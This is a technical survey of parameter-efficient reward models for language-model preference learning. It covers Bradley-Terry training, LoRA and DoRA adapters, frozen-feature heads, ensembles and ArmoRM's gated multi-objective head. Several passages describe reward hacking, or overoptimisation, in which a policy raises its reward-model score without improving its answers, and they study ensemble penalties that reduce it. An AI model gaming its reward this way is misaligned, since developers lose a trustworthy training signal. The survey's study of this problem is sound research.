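# Parameter-efficient reward models for preference learning in language models

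## What a reward model is and what makes one efficient

A reward model scores a language model's answers to prompts. Developers train it on recorded preferences until it tends to give higher scores to the answers that people or another model preferred. They then use its scores in place of those judgements when asking a person each time would be too slow or costly. Most reward models start from a pretrained language model, and a large one is expensive to train and run. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper designs, and some small reward models have matched models many times their size on public tests.

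### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of collecting them. Annotators see a prompt with two or more answers and pick the better one, grade how much better it is, or rank a batch of four or more, and the developers convert the result into pairs. Often a strong language model labels the answers instead. The labels are noisy. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy at 60 to 70% for several older human-labelled test sets, because annotators disagree with one another.

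A reward model is built on a pretrained language model, called the backbone, which turns the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers, its internal features. Ordinarily, a final layer converts those features into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a scalar head, a linear layer with a single output. The reward model's ability to tell answers apart comes almost entirely from the backbone, which has billions of parameters. If the backbone produces 4,096 features, the head has only 4,096 weights and perhaps a constant.

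Preference pairs contain no target scores, only the information that one answer beat another. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the two. Write $r_c$ for the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ for the score of the rejected one. The probability of the recorded preference is then

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

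and the training loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = -\ln P = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,r_r - r_c}\right)$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the probability is about 0.73 and the loss about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50 and a loss of 0.69, and a lead of 3.0 for the chosen answer gives 0.95 and 0.05. Training therefore changes the model most on pairs that it ranks wrongly and hardly at all on pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

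Scores of 102 and 101 would also give a probability of 0.73. The loss constrains only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. For the same reason, the raw scores of two reward models are not comparable. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) therefore had to convert scores into ranks in *RewardBench 2* before testing whether reward models favour text from their own backbone.

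Some reward models have no scalar head. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey, also describes generative reward models, which write a judgement in text, and models that compare two answers directly. Benchmark tables often include language models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to preference pairs without a separate reward model. Such a model's implicit score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability it assigns to the answer and the probability its starting version assigned. Computing that score requires both the trained model and the starting one.

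### What the scores are for

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, known as the policy, writes answers to prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-N selection samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Data filtering uses similar selection to choose training data. For example, developers can sample many answers to existing prompts, rank them with a reward model and train further on the best.

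All of these uses favour answers that the reward model overrates. If it rewards length, longer answers are favoured whether or not they are better. Raising the score without improving the answer is called reward hacking.

The uses also differ in how much scoring they require. Filtering a dataset is a one-time job, while a service that uses best-of-16 must score sixteen answers for every request.

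### Three meanings of "efficient"

"Efficient" can refer to the number of parameters changed during training, the total number of parameters in the model, or the compute needed to score one answer. Reducing one does not necessarily reduce the others.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a backbone's weights and trains only thin matrices alongside them. Training a 70-billion-parameter reward model this way takes relatively little memory for a model of that size, because only a small fraction of the weights need gradients and optimiser memory. Scoring an answer still requires running every token of the prompt and the answer through all 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone occupy 140 gigabytes, more than a single 80-gigabyte H100 processor can hold. By the usual rule of thumb of about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the model needs nearly nine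 times as much computation as an 8-billion-parameter model on the same text.

Malik and colleagues, who worked mainly on H100s, needed around 8 minutes to run their benchmark on an average 8-billion-parameter model and 30 minutes on an average 70-billion-parameter one. The difference in total GPU time is probably larger than this factor of about four, since the bigger model would normally run on more GPUs.

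Fully training a 3-billion-parameter model updates far more parameters than a typical LoRA run on the 70-billion-parameter backbone, but the smaller model needs a small fraction of the compute to score each answer.

Reward models of equal size can need very different amounts of compute to run. A scalar head needs one pass over the prompt and the answer, and the hardware processes all their tokens in parallel. A generative reward model writes its judgement one token at a time, with a further pass for each. Comparing answers directly can also add compute, because 32 answers need only 32 separate scores but form 496 possible pairs. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had reward models score 32 answers per prompt. They built a separate set of pairs for language models acting as judges, which could not easily handle 32 answers at once.

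| Constructed example | Parameters trained | Parameters in total | Work for one scored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B backbone, LoRA, scalar head | A small fraction of 70B | Slightly over 70B | One pass through 70B |
| 3B backbone, full training, scalar head | 3B | 3B | One pass through 3B |
| 8B backbone, LoRA, written judgement | A small fraction of 8B | Slightly over 8B | One pass through 8B, then one more for each token written |

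### The benchmarks

Six public benchmarks recur in studies of small reward models. Each measures how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer already labeled as better. A good result does not necessarily carry over to RLHF or best-of-N selection.

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, contains 2,985 preference pairs in four sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Random guessing scores 50%. The final score also includes older preference test sets, at half the weight of a section. ArmoRM, the 8-billion-parameter model that led the 2024 table, averages 90.8 on the four sections and 89.0 with the older sets included. Two RewardBench scores are comparable only if both include the older sets or both leave them out.

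RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains (factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and focus), each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the model passes if it scores the correct answer highest. Random guessing gives 25%. The sixth domain, ties, covers questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score combines two tests: whether every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so each prompt in a small domain has more weight. For example, getting ten more of the 160 instruction-following prompts right raises the overall score by about one point.

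*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style can keep a reward model from detecting an error. It has about 1,330 prompts, each with a correct and a wrong answer, in most cases from the same language model. Each answer appears in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy covers pairs in the same style, "easy" accuracy covers pairs in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy covers pairs in which the wrong answer does. Guessing gives 50% on each. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

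**PPE** (Preference Proxy Evaluations), the benchmark of Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The first has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. It measures how often a reward model agrees with ordinary users, and random guessing scores 50%. The second has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from the same model that are automatically checked for correctness. Besides accuracy on pairs, Frick and colleagues plot how often the top-scoring answer is correct as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. If the curve falls, the added candidates include wrong answers that the reward model scores above the correct ones.

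**RMB** (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. It contains about 17,000 pairs and a best-of-N set, in which a model must score the winning answer above each of at least two losing answers. A model that assigned scores at random would pass at most a third of those lists. The labels come from GPT-4, and on a sample of 200 pairs human annotators agreed with them 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. RMB therefore partly measures agreement with GPT-4, and small differences between the top-scoring models are hard to interpret.

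**JudgeBench** is the smallest of the six. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept 350 pairs of one correct and one subtly wrong answer. They designed it for language models acting as judges, which see each pair twice with the order reversed and fail if they contradict themselves. A judge guessing at random would therefore score 25%. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't matter and random guessing would score 50%. This difference somewhat favors reward models when they are compared with judges on this benchmark.

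Scores on some of these tests have risen quickly. The best model that Malik and colleagues listed on RewardBench 2 in 2025 scored 84.1. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports scores of 94.0 and 94.7 for Gemma-4-31B, a general language model used as a judge. As scores approach the maximum, a benchmark can show less of a difference between small and large models.

### What a tie between small and large could mean

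When a small reward model scores as well as a large one, a leaderboard seldom shows whether the cause is its design, its training data, its backbone or the test. On RewardBench in 2024, ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0, while Starling-RM-34B, with 34 billion, scored 81.4. ArmoRM has a head that scores several qualities separately, while Starling learned a single score from rankings of several answers. They also had different training data and backbones from different families, Llama 3 and Yi. Any of these differences could account for the gap. The choice of test matters as well, because Starling scores higher than ArmoRM on RMB, where Zhou and colleagues report 0.712 and 0.646.

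On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues found gaps of only two and four points between larger and smaller reward models from the same developers, and suggested that the quality of the training data matters more than size. That may be right, but their results are weak evidence for it. The two-point gap is a difference of 7 pairs out of 350, between a 27-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one whose backbones come from different families. On the coding pairs, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%, so that part of the test could not have revealed an advantage of size.

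To separate the explanations, researchers have to compare models that differ in only one respect, such as backbone size, training data, or the head. To find out whether the test is responsible, they have to evaluate the same models on a different test.

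## Training only a small part of the backbone

The cleanest test of parameter-efficient training uses the same backbone and preference pairs throughout and varies only how many weights the training may update. Researchers at Google ran this test in 2024 and concluded that a reward model performs about as well when more than 99.9% of its weights stay frozen. Their results suggest a small loss, averaging roughly one percentage point for the largest text model they tested.

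### LoRA, DoRA and frozen layers

A backbone consists mostly of large weight matrices. Full tuning may change every number in them, while LoRA adds a correction to a frozen matrix $W$, built from two thin matrices $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ is $d \times k$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. Their product has the same shape as $W$ but depends on $r(d + k)$ trainable numbers instead of $dk$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and $r$ is its rank. A $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536, or 0.39% of that number, but the correction can act along at most eight independent directions out of 4,096.

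$B$ starts at zero, so the reward model begins training with exactly the pretrained model's features. The scalar head has no pretrained values to correct, so developers usually train it in full alongside the adapter (the pair $B$ and $A$), as *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) does for its reward model.

Developers also choose which matrices get an adapter. The reward model in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) has them only on the attention matrices, which control how tokens draw information from one another. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) put rank-16 adapters on every linear layer of two 400-million-parameter models, adding 8.1 million parameters to each, about 2% of its size. They also divided $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$, because under the usual scaling the adapter's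 gradients shrink as the rank grows and a higher rank brings little benefit.

DoRA (weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation) is a variant of LoRA from 2024. It splits each column of the matrix into a direction and a length and trains the two separately:

$$W' = m\,\frac{W + BA}{\lVert W + BA \rVert}$$

The denominator is the length of each column, and $m$ replaces it with one trainable length per column. For the same 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this adds 4,096 parameters and brings the total to 0.42%. TinyRM, a family of small reward models covered later, uses DoRA.

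In layer freezing, developers train the top layers of the backbone directly, without adapters, and leave the lower layers unchanged. Training the top 8 of 32 equally sized layers updates a quarter of the layer weights, far more than LoRA does, but backpropagation can stop at the lowest trained layer.

Linear probing trains the head and nothing else. If $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the backbone's features for the chosen and the rejected answer, and $w$ is the head's list of weights, the Bradley-Terry probability becomes

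$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (h_c - h_r)}}$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two lists of features. The features never change during training, so developers can compute them once, store them, and fit many heads with very little computation.

### Where the savings come from

Besides the weights, training must store a gradient for every trained parameter, and Adam, the most common optimiser, also keeps two running averages for each parameter. For an 8-billion-parameter model with two bytes for each weight and gradient and four bytes for each average, full tuning needs 16 gigabytes for the weights, 16 for the gradients and 64 for the averages. If LoRA trains 0.1% of the parameters, the gradients and averages together need 0.08 gigabytes instead of 80.

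The frozen weights still take up 16 gigabytes. Training must also store activations, the intermediate results for each token used to compute gradients. With long inputs, these can take up more memory than everything else. Total memory use therefore falls proportionally much less than the number of trained parameters.

The gain in speed is smaller still. Training on a token takes three steps with roughly equal amounts of arithmetic: running the model forwards, tracing the error back through its layers, and calculating how each weight should change. LoRA avoids most of the third step but needs the other two, so it should run about 1.5 times as fast as full tuning, although memory limits and communication between processors can raise or lower this figure.

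When training ends, developers can add $BA$ to $W$ once and discard the adapter. The merged matrix has the same shape as the original, so scoring takes as much computation as it would after full tuning. Developers can instead keep the adapters separate, which lets several reward models share one copy of the backbone in memory but adds a little computation for each answer.

### Google's comparison of LoRA with full tuning

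In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained reward models both ways. Their backbones were Google's text model PaLM 2, in sizes XXS, XS and S, and Gemini Pro, which also takes images as input. The researchers put adapters on every attention matrix and tried ranks from 1 to 32.

The reward models learned five tasks. Three used preference pairs to teach the models to identify the less harmful of two chatbot answers, the Reddit comment that readers found more helpful, and the better summary of a Reddit post. The fourth was to judge actions on an Android phone screen, and the fifth concerned answers to questions about images. The table gives percentage accuracy on the first four.

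| Backbone | Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | Phone actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 S | Full | 76.6 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| | LoRA, rank 1 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 77.2 | 90.8 |
| | LoRA, rank 4 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 91.2 |
| | LoRA, rank 8 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 92.0 |
| | LoRA, rank 16 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 92.2 |
| PaLM 2 XS | Full | 77.0 | 82.0 | 78.1 | 88.6 |
| | LoRA, rank 4 | – | 81.8 | 76.8 | 89.7 |
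| | LoRA, rank 8 | 76.8 | 82.6 | – | 89.2 |
| PaLM 2 XXS | Full | 73.4 | 80.2 | 75.4 | 84.4 |
| | LoRA, rank 4 | – | 77.8 | 73.2 | 85.8 |
| | LoRA, rank 8 | 72.5 | 79.3 | – | 87.1 |

On questions about images, Gemini Pro with LoRA scored between 0.6 and 1.2 points below full tuning at all five ranks tested.

LoRA's peak memory was 43% of full tuning's on harmlessness, 48% on helpfulness, 50% on summaries, 56% on phone actions and 74% on image questions. Training was 1.6 times as fast on harmlessness, 1.5 times on helpfulness, 1.7 times on summaries, 1.9 times on phone actions and 1.15 times on image questions. The abstract's "up to 90% faster" refers to the 1.9 times speed, not a 90% cut in training time. At that speed, a run that took ten hours with full tuning would take a little over five, while on image questions it would take almost nine.

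### Does LoRA really match full tuning?

Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that LoRA reward models match fully tuned ones and that the choice of rank makes no significant difference. The harmlessness results leave considerable uncertainty about both claims. Accuracy on PaLM 2 S rises from 76.0% at rank 1 to 78.7% at rank 4 and 79.1% at rank 8, then drops to 75.0% at rank 16. If rank had a regular effect, the largest adapter would be unlikely to do worse than the smallest. Random variation of a few points between training runs is a likelier cause. The paper gives one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so LoRA's 2.5-point lead over full tuning at rank 8 is weak evidence that it is better on this task.

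Averaging over the four ranks removes some of the noise. On PaLM 2 S, LoRA then scores 0.6 points higher than full tuning on harmlessness, but 1.7 points lower on helpfulness, 0.9 lower on summaries and about 1.5 lower on phone actions. Of the 16 LoRA results for PaLM 2 S, 13 fall below full tuning, as do all five for Gemini Pro. The helpfulness gap is unlikely to come from the choice of test questions, because the validation and test sets each have about 18,400 examples, which puts the sampling error of a single accuracy figure near 0.3 points.

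The choice of learning rates may also explain the three results where LoRA beats full tuning on PaLM 2 S, all of which are on harmlessness or summaries. Sidahmed and colleagues tried five learning rates for these two tasks, and full tuning did best at the lowest. An even lower rate might have done better, in which case the table understates full tuning's performance on both tasks. For helpfulness and phone actions, the best rate for full tuning was inside the range they searched, and LoRA did worse than full tuning at every rank.

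They also report that LoRA comes closer to full tuning as the backbone grows. On the smallest backbone, LoRA trails by 0.9 to 2.4 points on all three text tasks. The gap closes with size on harmlessness and summaries, but helpfulness shows no steady trend. On phone actions, the trend is reversed. At rank 8, LoRA leads by 2.7 points on XXS and 0.6 on XS, but trails by 1.1 on S. With this much noise, three backbones are too few to establish a trend.

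Sidahmed and colleagues also acknowledge that all their test sets came from the same sources as the training data, and they leave generalisation and reward hacking to future work. Their reinforcement learning experiments do not address these questions either. They compared policies trained with and without LoRA, and kept the reward model the same within each dataset so that it would not affect the result. They did not compare a policy trained against a LoRA reward model with one trained against a fully tuned reward model.

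### Later evidence on LoRA

Two searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning for reward models on RewardBench or a newer benchmark, though one may exist. In the closest well-controlled study, Alderete and colleagues trained models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Some of these models are built like a reward model, with a new head on a pretrained backbone, but they learn from labels on single prompts instead of preference pairs.

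Full tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points at conventional learning rates. When Alderete and colleagues used the same search to choose the learning rate for each method, the two performed equivalently, within a margin fixed beforehand and over up to 15 training runs per setting. They ran this search only on an encoder, a model that reads text in both directions. Most reward models are built on decoders, which read from left to right, and it is not yet known whether the two methods are equivalent on those.

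Alderete and colleagues review similar results from other kinds of task. Chen and colleagues (2022) selected their models on a separate set of examples, ran each setting 10 to 20 times, and found LoRA 0.7 to 1.9 points behind full tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. The average deficit on PaLM 2 S, about 0.9 points, falls within that range. Dettmers and colleagues (2023) found that adapters on two of the attention matrices fell short of full tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model, while adapters on every linear layer matched it. Google's adapters covered all the attention matrices but no others, so broader coverage might have reduced the deficit.

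Evidence on whether full tuning outperforms LoRA is mixed for language models that are not reward models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning with the best reward scored 0.330 with full tuning and 0.295 with LoRA. With a weaker reward, the scores were 0.296 and 0.295. In *AdaMame* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions reached 60.6% accuracy with LoRA and 59.2% with full tuning.

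Rank may matter more when preference data are scarce. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) reports results for an embedding model (a model that turns text into a list of numbers) trained on 750 examples. Accuracy rose from 67.6% at rank 4 to 68.7% at rank 16, then fell to 63.8% at rank 64. This was a single run, but the drop at rank 64 is large, and overfitting would explain it. The Google results come from datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, so they offer little guidance for a developer with a few hundred.

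### Heads on frozen features

Training only a head takes far less time than LoRA. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, compared the two on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. One reward model was a rank-8 LoRA version of Gemma. The others were small networks or decision trees that took Gemma's 2,048 frozen features as input. With 10,000 training examples, the LoRA version took 4,755 seconds on an older GPU and the small network took 33. The 33 seconds appear to exclude the time spent computing the features, which Sun and colleagues do in advance so they can reuse them.

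The heads matched the LoRA model on harmlessness but did worse on helpfulness, where the LoRA model gained more from additional and cleaner labels. When labels were scarce, or wrong about 45% of the time, the heads did as well as the LoRA model or better. A larger reward model supplied all the labels, with errors added artificially, so the results show how well each method recovers that model's preferences and only indirectly how well it would learn from people.

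Even a linear head can have too many weights for its data. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, froze Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 features, and trained heads on as few as 800 preference pairs. Adding a penalty that pushes most of the head's weights to zero raised accuracy by at least 3%. With 800 pairs, about 4.5% of the weights, or some 92 features, stayed in use. Their theory explains why the penalty helps. Without it, the error in the estimated scores grows in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of pairs. If only $k$ features matter, the best achievable error grows with $k\log(d/k)/n$, which for 92 of 2,048 features is about a seventh as large, ignoring constants. When the whole model was tuned, the same penalty raised accuracy by only 0.9%.

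Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, read features from the model that writes the answers, so scoring needs no second language model. Their method, SWIFT, takes the features from all layers at each token $t$ and computes two numbers from them, a reward $r_t$ and a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The score of the whole answer is the weighted average

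$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, this takes about 270,000 parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, SWIFT averaged 57.5% in best-of-N selection over three generators and three values of N, compared with 52.9% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork.

The comparison favours SWIFT, because Guo and colleagues trained it on correct and incorrect solutions to the same kinds of problem, written by the same generator. To test how much this mattered, they fine-tuned Eurus, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on the same data. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Eurus rose from 84.8% to 88.4%, close to SWIFT's 89.0%. On MATH, which is harder, it rose only from 51.0% to 51.1%. Training data therefore seem to explain most of SWIFT's lead over Eurus on GSM8K but not on MATH. These results are weak evidence about qualities such as helpfulness,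 for which there is no correct answer to check.

Small heads are also useful in reinforcement learning. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a linear probe on a frozen model that predicts whether GPT-4o would judge that an answer meets a given criterion. The probe's 3,766 labels cost about $2.43. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model keeps learning as the policy changes. Only the reward model's head is updated, because retraining the whole model each time would take too much compute. ArmoRM also trains heads on a frozen backbone.

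A frozen backbone limits what any head can learn, because the head can only reweight existing features. Pairwise accuracy may also be a poor guide to how useful a head is. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), retraining a linear head on checked policy outputs made it better at picking the best image caption but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

### Ensembles of cheap reward models

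Several reward models trained on the same pairs tend to disagree about answers unlike any in the data. Developers can use that disagreement as a warning of reward hacking, which papers on ensembles call overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests two cautious scoring rules. One takes the lowest score any member gives, and the other subtracts a penalty that grows with the members' disagreement. With PPO, these rules always reduced overoptimisation. But an ensemble of five fully tuned models needs five complete backbones.

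With LoRA, the members of an ensemble can share one backbone and differ only in their adapters. Five rank-8 adapters on the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix add 2% to its weights. Sharing the backbone saves memory but little computation, because each adapter changes the features from the first adapted layer onwards, so every member needs its own pass through the backbone.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) tests this design on summarisation. Training a policy on the members' average score still led to significant overoptimisation, but subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the members removed it. With the penalty, the policy scored lower on the ensemble but higher on a separate reward model that stood in for human judgement. An ensemble that only averages its members may therefore offer little protection against overoptimisation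 in reinforcement learning. A search for LoRA reward ensembles returned only papers from 2023 and 2024.

Ensemble members that differ only in their heads need even less compute, since one pass through the backbone serves them all. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes such an ensemble, with the shared backbone trained along with the heads. However, the members' predictions can differ less because they all use the same features.

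Sun and colleagues repeated the ensemble experiments with frozen features, training and testing 12,000 small models in less than a day without a GPU. Averaging ten models improved the results significantly, even without a penalty for disagreement. The benefit shrank when the label error rate fell to about 5%, which suggests that much of it came from averaging out mistakes in the training data.

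## Multi-objective heads and gating networks

ArmoRM, the 8-billion-parameter model that led RewardBench in 2024, scores 19 qualities of an answer separately and weights them according to the prompt. Its developers froze the backbone and trained only the head that produces these scores and weights. The model scored 89.0, close to the 89.3 of a 340-billion-parameter model, while the same backbone with its original single-score head had scored 83.6. The new head was also trained on new data, so the cause of the gain is uncertain. When researchers added a similar head to a stronger reward model, the score hardly changed.

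### How ArmoRM scores an answer

Some preference datasets begin as ratings. UltraFeedback, for example, contains ratings of each answer on several qualities, which developers then convert into pairs. After the conversion, a 5 against a 1 looks the same as a 3 against a 2. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) designed ArmoRM to learn directly from the ratings.

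The backbone, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reads the prompt $x$ followed by the answer $y$. Its features at the last token, $h(x,y)$, are a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear layer turns them into 19 scores, one per objective:

$$r_i(x,y) = w_i \cdot h(x,y), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 19$$

Training chooses the weights $w_i$ that minimise the squared difference between each score and the recorded rating $t_i$:

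$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_{19}} \; \sum_{(x,y)} \; \sum_{i \text{ rated}} \left( w_i \cdot h(x,y) - t_i \right)^2$$

The ratings cover 19 objectives and about 585,000 examples from eight datasets. Five objectives come from HelpSteer (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), five from UltraFeedback, and five from a dataset about code. The remaining four are a safe-or-unsafe label and three ratings of general quality. Wang, Xiong and colleagues rescaled all the ratings to a range of 0 to 1. They kept similar objectives separate, such as the two for helpfulness, because people rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, following different instructions. No example has all 19 ratings, so the loss skips the missing ones. Because the backbone is frozen, fitting one objective doesn't affect the others, and this step amounts to 19 ordinary linear regressions.

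Most of the objectives turned out to rise with verbosity. A weighted sum with no negative weights would inherit that bias, so ArmoRM subtracts a share of the verbosity score from each objective:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i \, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the value at which $r_i'$ has zero rank correlation with the verbosity score across UltraFeedback. Suppose a long answer scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.70 for verbosity, and a short one scores 0.75 and 0.30. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the adjusted scores are 0.625 and 0.675, so the short answer ranks higher. The correction relies on the model's estimate of verbosity rather than a word count, and the correlation is zero only on average over one dataset, so longer answers may still have an advantage on other kinds of prompts.

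A gating network then sets the weight of each objective. It is a small network whose final step, a softmax, makes the weights non-negative and makes them add up to 1:

$$g(x) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{MLP}(h(x))\big)$$

Its input, $h(x)$, is the backbone's features at the last token of the prompt. Llama reads from left to right, so these features don't depend on the answer, and the pass over the prompt and answer produces them anyway. The gate therefore adds almost nothing to the cost of scoring. The final score is the weighted sum

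$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$$

Two answers to the same prompt always receive the same weights. An answer that is better on every adjusted objective therefore wins whatever the gate does. Substituting the earlier formulas gives

$$R(x,y) = \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(w_i - \lambda_i w_{\text{verbosity}}\big) \right] \cdot h(x,y)$$

The expression in brackets is a list of 4,096 weights, like an ordinary scalar head. A scalar head applies the same list to every prompt, while ArmoRM combines 19 fixed lists into a new one for each prompt.

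To train the gate, Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze the 19 regression heads as well as the backbone and used the Bradley-Terry loss with one extra trainable number, $\beta$:

$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,\beta (R_r - R_c)}\right)$$

Here $R_c$ and $R_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Scores between 0 and 1 differ too little for the loss without $\beta$. A lead of 0.02 would give a probability of only 0.505 that the chosen answer is preferred, compared with 0.88 when $\beta$ is at its starting value of 100.

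### An example with three objectives

This example uses a simplified ArmoRM with three objectives to compare two answers on two prompts, a mathematics problem and a request for dangerous instructions. Answer A is direct and complete, while answer B is cautious and leaves out details. Each answer has the same adjusted scores on both prompts, to isolate the effect of the gate. All the numbers are invented.

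| | Correctness | Helpfulness | Safety | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | | |
| Answer B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | | |
| Weights, mathematics prompt | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Weights, safety prompt | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

On the mathematics prompt, A's score is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.84, well above B's. On the safety prompt, the gate moves most of the weight to safety, and B scores higher. Fixed equal weights would give A 0.70 and B 0.67 on both prompts, so the model would score the complete answer higher even for the dangerous request.

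A leads by 0.30 on each of correctness and helpfulness but trails by 0.50 on safety. The ranking therefore reverses once the weight on safety exceeds 0.375, no matter how the gate splits the remaining weight between the other two.

### What ArmoRM costs to train

The regression layer has 19 × 4,096 = 77,824 weights. The gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 6.3 million parameters, with about 4.2 million in the first hidden layer, 2.1 million in the next two combined and 19,000 in the output layer. Together, the regression layer and gate make up about 0.08% of the model's parameters.

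Wang, Xiong and colleagues worked from saved features, so they could fit the regressions on an ordinary CPU and train the gate on a single GPU. They trained it on 10,000 batches of 1,024 pairs, roughly ten passes through a million pairs.

These figures leave out the step that took the most compute, which was training the backbone. The backbone was FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that Dong and colleagues had already trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. A developer who started with plain Llama 3 would have to do that training too, or else fit the heads to features from a model that had not been trained to separate good answers from bad.

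The earlier training probably matters. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MRMBench, a benchmark that tests a reward model's features instead of its scores. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen features to predict ratings of six qualities, including harmlessness. The classifier separated harmful from harmless answers 83.2% of the time with FsfairX's features, compared with 77.1% with those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general chat model.

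### Where the 5.4 points came from

Most of ArmoRM's gain over FsfairX comes from two sections of RewardBench.

| Section | FsfairX | ArmoRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | −2.5 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 76.8 | +11.7 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 | +4.4 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 | +10.9 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 | −0.6 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 | +5.4 |

Wang, Xiong and colleagues credit the multi-objective design and the gate for ArmoRM's improvement over FsfairX. But ArmoRM also adds a verbosity correction and more training data, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports a version with any one of these four changes removed.

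ArmoRM's gain over FsfairX came entirely from using the same features differently. On the harder version of MRMBench, Huo and colleagues report identical results for the two models on all six qualities, averaging 64.0%. On the easier version, ArmoRM averages 76.6% and FsfairX 76.4%. This is the expected result when the backbone is frozen.

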